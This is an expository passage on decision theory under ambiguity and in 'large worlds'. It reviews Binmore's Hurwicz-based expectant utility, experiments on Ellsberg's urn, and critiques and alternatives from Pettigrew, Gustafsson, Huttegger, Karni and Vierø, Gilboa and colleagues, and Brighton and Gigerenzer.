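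By 2017 Binmore preferred a geometric mean of the lower and upper probabilities, p^(1−α) × P^α. His reasons are that it builds in ambiguity aversion, since a geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and that Bayes' rule still works for updating upper and lower probabilities. But a geometric mean is zero whenever p is zero. A bet on white would be worth no more than a ticket that cannot win, and the same is true of the Martian's bets on odd and on even. Most events that Alice has only just noticed will contain no measured event of positive probability, so the rule would often be no more useful than maximin. It also fails the requirement about the two coins, since the geometric mean of 1/3 and 2/3 with equal weights is about 0.47. Binmore mentions the preference only in a note in his 2017 paper and does not discuss these cases there.

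### How people bet on Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg predicted in 1961 that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or white" than on "red or white". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that it is less likely. Many experiments have confirmed his prediction. Binmore and colleagues tested how much of this behaviour the Hurwicz criterion could explain.

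The experimenters used cards instead of balls and varied the proportion of red. Three questions narrowed the proportion at which a subject was indifferent between red and black to one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2. Three more did the same for the two-colour bets. Someone who regards black and white as equally likely switches at 1/3 in both cases. A subject who followed the Hurwicz criterion with α = 1/4 would switch at 0.2 for single colours and at about 0.43 for pairs.

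To remove any suspicion of cheating, the experimenters counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of the subjects, shuffled the cards by machine, and had a subject turn up the third card from the top. Later a computer picked two of each subject's 24 choices to play for money. The first version ran at Harvard. The second, with 76 subjects in London, replaced descriptions like "not red" with "black and white". The third left out some paired questions that would have let a shrewd subject cancel the ambiguity by betting on black in one and white in the other.

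About a third of the observations fell in the four squares around (1/3, 1/3) on a 64-square grid, compared with the one in sixteen expected from random answers. The team then fitted a model to the two London versions. The average switching point was 0.312, and subjects followed their underlying preference 90% of the time when that meant an ambiguity-averse answer and 80% of the time when it meant an ambiguity-loving one. A version of the model with no ambiguity aversion was rejected at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The results refuted the Hurwicz criterion with α well below 1/2.

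The finding of little ambiguity aversion depends partly on how one counts. The team counted subjects as averse only if they were averse in both kinds of choice. On the single-colour questions alone, 53%, 68% and 73% of observations in the three versions would have counted as averse, where random answers would give 50% and earlier studies commonly report 60–70%. For pairs of colours, the figures were 65%, 46% and 48%. The team suggests that the ambiguity is harder to spot in a pair.

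The results don't show whether α *ought* to be 1/2, because the experiment measures what people do, while Binmore says that his theory concerns only rational behaviour. The results also could not favour his theory over Savage's, because the Hurwicz criterion with α = 1/2 predicts the same choices as equal probabilities for black and white. The team had also tried to make the subjects' world small. The subjects knew all the colours in advance, and no surprise event occurred.

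### Middling outcomes and split states

The axioms from 2009 have an awkward consequence, which Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, explains with a simplified version of a theorem by Hurwicz. Consider three options that pay either £100 or nothing:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £100 |
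| C | £100 | £100 | £0 |

When Alice compares A with B, states 2 and 3 are duplicates, so she may merge them. Each option then pays £100 in one of two states, so by symmetry she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between B and C, which differ only by swapping states 1 and 3. She is therefore indifferent between A and C.

Any option that pays £100 in state 1, between £0 and £100 in state 2, and nothing in state 3 is at least as good as A and no better than C, so Alice must be indifferent between it, A and C. She therefore cannot care whether the payment in state 2 is £1 or £99. Pettigrew shows that a rule satisfying such conditions can depend only on the best and worst results, and finds this too restrictive. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis reach a similar result in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, from two axioms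 and without using a list of states.

Gustafsson uses the same pattern of payments to prove an impossibility. C is never worse than A and is better in state 2, so it seems Alice should prefer it. But if she does, she cannot satisfy all the other conditions: transitivity, symmetry between states, indifference to splitting states, and a ranking that ignores added options. Binmore's own axioms avoid contradiction only because they require a preference when one option is better in *every* state. He could add a rule that dominance breaks ties, but Alice would then be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring C to A, which violates transitivity. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule is sensitive to how one divides the states, so Binmore's objection to Laplace would count against all of them.

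Critics have disputed some of these conditions. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz mentions an argument that risk-averse people may violate the stronger dominance condition, and another that polite people may change their ranking when an option is added. A polite guest might take the smaller of two slices of cake, but take the larger of the two if an even larger third slice is added. Schwarz replies that the conditions still conflict for someone who cares only about her own immediate pleasure, because neither argument applies to her.

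Binmore's later theory drops the merging postulate, which is very close to the condition about splitting states that he used against Laplace in 2009. Dropping the postulate answers Pettigrew's complaint, since the middle prize now affects expectant utility, as the rise from 0.5 to 0.527 showed. It does not answer Gustafsson's, because his proof needs only two levels of utility and Binmore still allows merging for gambles with two prizes. If the Martian can tell all 36 numbers apart, a bet on the number 1 has p = 0 and P = 1/2, and so does a bet that wins on any number from 1 to 17. At α = 1/2 she values both at 1/4, although the second bet wins whenever the first does and on sixteen other numbers too.

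For gambles with more than two prizes, Binmore's theory now has the fault he found in Laplace's. Alice values a gamble at 0.25 or 0.375 depending on whether she lists two events or one. Binmore replies that she must fix her list before looking at the gambles and always calculate from it. He also proves that adding an independent lottery to the list, such as a coin toss, changes nothing under the Hurwicz criterion. But a surprise makes her ask new questions about the world, and these add events to her list that are not independent lotteries. The value of an old gamble can then change even if she has learned nothing about how likely it is to pay.

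## Replies from reviewers, Bayesians and other decision theorists

Game theorists were defending the Bayesian framework against Binmore almost twenty years before *Rational Decisions*. In a conference paper written around 1990, he called the foundations of game theory "a mess". In *Discussion of* "Foundations of game theory", the economist Eddie Dekel agreed that the foundations were inadequate but thought the Bayesian ones worth keeping.

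Binmore objected that Robert Aumann's model leaves the players nothing to choose, because each state describes everything, including what every player does. Dekel answered that each player can have a separate list of states that leaves out her own choice. At a penalty kick, the goalkeeper's states would be kicks to the left and right, and the kicker's would be dives to the left and right. Common knowledge that both players are rational would still rule out strategies that no rational player would use. But game theorists usually assume that all players start from the same prior, and Dekel saw no appealing version of that assumption for players with different states.

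Dekel did not discuss small worlds, and Binmore's later view that games are small makes this part of the quarrel less important. Two of Dekel's other points still matter. Binmore wanted to model players as computing machines, and Dekel replied that such models would also rest on intuition, since their results often depend on details such as how the modeller introduces random errors. Dekel also warned critics against building a "half-Bayesian model". Binmore's expectant utility is arguably one, because it keeps the old probabilities of measured events and a version of the sure-thing principle. Binmore would probably accept the description, since he called the theory a minimal extension.

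### Small models of large problems

A Bayesian can say that the theory describes an ideal, and that an ideal is not wrong just because people find it hard to reach. Small models would then approximate the calculation that an unlimited mind would make.

Sam Savage defends his father's approach in his commentary on *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. By his account, they blame the failures of macroeconomic models on recessions, wars, new technologies and things nobody has yet dreamt of, and complain that economists pushed the theory beyond the limits his father set. Savage does not mention Binmore, but he agrees with him that economists went beyond those limits. He denies only that this makes small models irrelevant. He argues that a paper aeroplane, which flies, is a better start for someone who wants to build an airliner than a handsome plastic-brick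 replica, which does not.

Sam Savage's practical proposal is to join many small models. Suppose a severe pandemic and a mild one are equally likely, and the severe one would cost each of two hospitals £10 million while the mild one would cost them nothing. If each hospital simulates its losses separately and someone combines the results as if they were independent, the chance of losing £20 million appears to be 1/4, but it is 1/2 because the same pandemic hits both. Savage would store the uncertain pandemic as a long list of simulated cases and have both hospitals use the same list in the same order. Adding their losses case by case then gives the right answer, and different teams can replace their parts of the model as the world changes.

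This solves the problem of fitting small models together. But the list contains only the cases that somebody put in it, so it leaves out a computer virus that closes both hospitals if nobody thought of one. Sam Savage doubts that the method will lead to large-world models. He compares a model to the instruments in a glider. He could not fly the glider until his instructor made him look out of the windscreen, and he wants pilots to have both the instruments and the view. This is similar to massaging, in which Alice checks her numbers against her gut feelings, except that he does not expect modelling to end in a finished prior.

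The appeal to an ideal faces a deeper difficulty, which Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) describe in *Rationality of Belief* without mentioning Binmore. They consider a "Grand State Space", in which every state specifies everything that could matter. Any information that might help a person choose a prior is then part of the description of the states. Her prior therefore has to express what she believed before she had that information, so she has nothing to base it on, however much computing power she has.

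Massaging could avoid this, because Alice judges the posteriors first and works back to the prior. But she must be able to list the evidence she might see, and Binmore says she cannot do that in a large world. The Bayesian appeal to an ideal is therefore much more convincing for chess than for macroeconomics. A chess position has a correct evaluation that a program can approximate, even if nobody can calculate it, whereas nobody has said which prior an economist's small model is supposed to approximate.

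### Learning about kinds nobody has listed

The philosopher Simon Huttegger offers a more constructive answer. In *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds* (2017), he argues that a learner can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information she has, even if she knows only a fragment of the situation. In *Large Worlds*, a chapter of his book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), he looks for learning rules that leave room for new concepts.

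Huttegger starts from two familiar learning rules. In *fictitious play*, a learner counts how often each state has occurred and chooses the act that would do best given those frequencies, so she must know the states, acts and outcomes. In *reinforcement learning*, she becomes more likely to repeat acts that have had good outcomes, so she needs to know only the acts and outcomes. Huttegger generalises both rules using the mathematics of *exchangeable random partitions*.

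An old problem about sampling species illustrates the idea. A naturalist in an unfamiliar forest cannot list the birds she might meet, but she can tell whether each bird is of a kind she has already seen. She can therefore partition her sightings into groups, one for each kind. This partition is exchangeable if its probability depends only on the number and sizes of the groups, and not on the order of the sightings.

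Hoppe's urn, named after the mathematician Fred Hoppe, produces probabilities of this type. The urn starts with one black ball. Whenever someone draws the black ball, she puts it back along with a ball of a new colour, and whenever she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. After nine draws the urn contains ten balls. If the naturalist reasons in the same way and has seen six finches and three thrushes, she gives the next bird a probability of 6/10 of being a finch, 3/10 of being a thrush and 1/10 of being something new. If the black ball had more weight, she would give something new a higher probability.

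The order of her sightings does not affect their probability, which she can calculate without a list of species. The probability that the first two of three birds are of one kind and the third of another is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that the first and third match and the second differs is also 1/2 × 1/3.

This improves on Savage's advice to add "something else" to the list, because it includes a rule for updating when something else turns up. If the tenth bird is a parrot, the probabilities for the eleventh are 6/11 for a finch, 3/11 for a thrush, 1/11 for a parrot and 1/11 for yet another kind. In this case a Bayesian can specify what Alice should believe after a surprise, which Binmore never did.

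But the naturalist had allowed for a new kind of bird, though she had not named the parrot. If she then notices that the finches appear in the morning and the thrushes at dusk, she will no longer want to ignore the order of her sightings, and the rule does not account for time of day. The same thing happened to Alice when all her late deliveries fell on a Friday. Huttegger accepts the general point, since he says that a rule's success within the available information does not establish that it is rational in a larger context.

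Huttegger and Binmore are therefore closer than they might seem. Huttegger cites Binmore in his book, including where he begins to discuss small-world rationality, but he poses the problem in Savage's terms. His result counts against the view that Bayesian learning requires a complete list of states. Binmore's example of Newton and the speed of light is harder for Huttegger to handle, because Newton's mistake was in the assumptions he used to describe every observation.

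### Adding states after a discovery

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more general rule in "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013). They were not replying to Binmore, but they addressed the same problem of growing awareness. Bayes' rule removes states that the evidence has ruled out and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. When a person discovers a new state, Karni and Vierø's rule shrinks the old probabilities in proportion to make room for it.

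The engineer with the broken machine began with probabilities of 0.5 for the pump, 0.3 for the valve and 0.2 for the sensor. Suppose she realises that the power supply could also be at fault and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other three probabilities must now add up to 0.8, so they become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, still in the ratio 5:3:2. If she later tests the power supply and finds that it works, her probabilities return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by Bayes' rule.

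A discovery can also split an old state into several, whose probabilities must add up to the old one. This lets a Bayesian reconstruct the change of mind that seemed to break Bayes' rule in the engineer's story. After ruling out the pump and studying the circuit diagram, she splits the valve's 0.6 into 0.57 for a broken valve with an alarm and 0.03 for a broken valve without one. She leaves the sensor at 0.4, because a broken sensor would not set off the alarm. Since the alarm has been silent, Bayes' rule gives the valve 0.03/0.43, or about 0.07, and the sensor about 0.93.

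The order of the two causes has changed, as Binmore said it might, but the engineer has used Bayes' rule at every step except when she made her list finer. I think this is the best available answer to his argument from surprise events.

The rule also shifts the difficulty to choosing the new probabilities. It doesn't produce the 0.2 for the power supply or the division of 0.6 into 0.57 and 0.03. The engineer has to supply those numbers herself, and Binmore could say that choosing them takes all the real thinking. His own rule would set the numbers mechanically. With α = 1/2, it values each part of the split at 0.3, because it assumes that she knows nothing beyond her old probabilities. It therefore wastes the information in the circuit diagram.

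Sometimes the ratios ought to change. Suppose the engineer favoured the pump over the valve because of a reading on a pressure gauge, and it now occurs to her that the gauge may be broken. She gives a broken gauge a probability of 0.4, and thinks that without the gauge she would have no reason to favour any of the three causes. If her old probabilities assumed that the gauge worked, the pump's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.43, and the valve's rises from 0.3 to 0.31. If they already allowed for both a working and a broken gauge, each old state splits in two, and the probabilities of the pump and valve stay at 0.5 and 0.3.

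Both calculations obey the rule, and which one is right depends on an assumption she had never examined. Similarly, Gustafsson found that rules for complete ignorance are sensitive to how one divides the states.

### When no prior is justified

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler share Binmore's doubt but do not look for a single rule to replace expected utility. Like him, they think consistency is too weak a standard. *Rationality of Belief* illustrates this with a graduate student, as Binmore does with his roulette player. The student is certain he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and remains just as certain, concluding that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him.

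Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler also think the demand for a prior can be too strong. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), they imagine a talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites", two words that mean nothing to the listener, and ask what probability she should give to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Like Binmore, they think the principle of insufficient reason doesn't help, because it gives 1/2 if she lists only "true" and "false" but 1/4 if she lists four ways the two classes could be related. Any number would be consistent, but they think it irrational to pick one and insist on it.

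In the earlier paper, Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with a coin about which nothing is known. A Bayesian will probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, and they complain that this hides the difference in evidence. The Bayesian has a good reply. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, ten heads in a row raise her probability of heads to 11/12 for the unknown coin, but only to about 0.505 for the tested one. The difference in evidence therefore affects how much she expects to learn from new tosses. Gilboa and colleagues can still ask why she should treat every bias as equally likely, which is also Binmore's objection to priors from ignorance.

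They propose a compromise between consistency and justification. In the 2009 paper, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official can keep to the default unless there is a good reason to change it, or can compare the worst case under each option.

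If the expected deaths per million are between 10 and 50 without the vaccine and between 0 and 56 with it, the default and the worst-case rule both favour leaving it out. Binmore's 2009 rule with α = 1/2 favours adding it, because the midpoint is 28 with the vaccine and 30 without. Binmore requires Alice to be able to rank all her options, which rules out a default, and he later rejected giving any extra weight to the worst case.

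Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither of their methods is perfectly rational, and say that some problems may have no perfectly rational answer. This leaves the official with little guidance when the methods disagree. In another example, a government is considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Gilboa and colleagues treat peace as the default and also recommend caution. But the worst case might be a nuclear attack by that country if it is left alone, so a worst-case analysis could favour war.

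Their argument about state spaces gives Binmore more support. It uses a second experiment by Ellsberg, in which one urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls and another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on either colour from the first urn than on either colour from the second. To show that this violates the sure-thing principle, one has to invent four states, one for each pair of colours the two urns might yield.

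A bet on black from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn pay the same whenever the two balls differ in colour. Changing this shared payoff in those states turns the first bet into a bet on black from the unknown urn, and the second into a bet on red from the known urn. Someone who preferred the first bet should still prefer it, and so should now choose the unknown urn, but people go on preferring the known one. Gilboa and colleagues point out that the person draws from only one urn, so she will never learn whether the balls would have differed.

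That alone is not a strong reason to ignore the principle. The experimenter could easily draw from the other urn afterwards, and it would be odd if doing so made her preferences irrational. The argument is better for decisions such as whether to rescue a bank, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

The invented states also multiply quickly. Gilboa and colleagues consider Mary, who is deciding whether to change jobs. If each job could lead to promotion, no change or redundancy, there are 3² = 9 states, one for each pair of results. Savage's theory requires her to rank all 3⁹ = 19,683 ways of assigning the three results to the nine states, though only two of them correspond to jobs she can have. Asking for complete and consistent preferences is much more reasonable when the problem comes with a short list of states, as a bet on one urn does.

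Neither paper mentions Binmore, but the earlier one helps explain how economists came to ignore Savage's caution. Gilboa and colleagues attribute much of this to John Harsanyi's work on games in 1967 and 1968. Harsanyi showed that one can treat a player's ignorance of her opponent's aims like ignorance of his cards, by adding an opening move in which chance selects the players' aims and beliefs. Economists then got used to putting every uncertainty into the state space. If this history is right, Binmore's exemption for game theory covers the models that led economists to think in large worlds.

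### Optimal answers and simple rules

The cognitive scientist Henry Brighton and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who is known for his work on simple rules of thumb, argue in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (2012) that the ideas of "rational" and "optimal" choice can do harm in large worlds. They contrast designing a 12-ounce soup can that uses as little tin as possible, a problem geometry can solve, with designing a flight control system, whose operating conditions nobody can fully specify. Like Binmore, they apply Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to the use of Savage's theory in large worlds.

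Even a soup can's best shape depends on how it is made. For a given volume, a closed cylinder uses the least tin when its height equals its diameter. But if the manufacturer cuts the round ends out of squares and throws away the corners, the best height is about 1.27 times the diameter. Each case is a small world with an optimal answer, but the manufacturer has to know something about factories to choose between them.

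In a large world, a simple rule may do better than optimisation because it requires fewer estimates. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and average return among 25 funds has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. Dividing the money equally requires none of these 350 numbers. If the estimates are poor, their errors can outweigh the gains from optimising.

The case for such a rule depends on how well it works in a particular environment, whereas Binmore judges decision rules mainly by their axioms. He tolerates Bayesian statisticians' priors when similar priors have worked well in similar problems, and he could accept the rule on the same terms. After a surprise, however, neither the statistician nor the investor can be sure that new problems still resemble the old ones.
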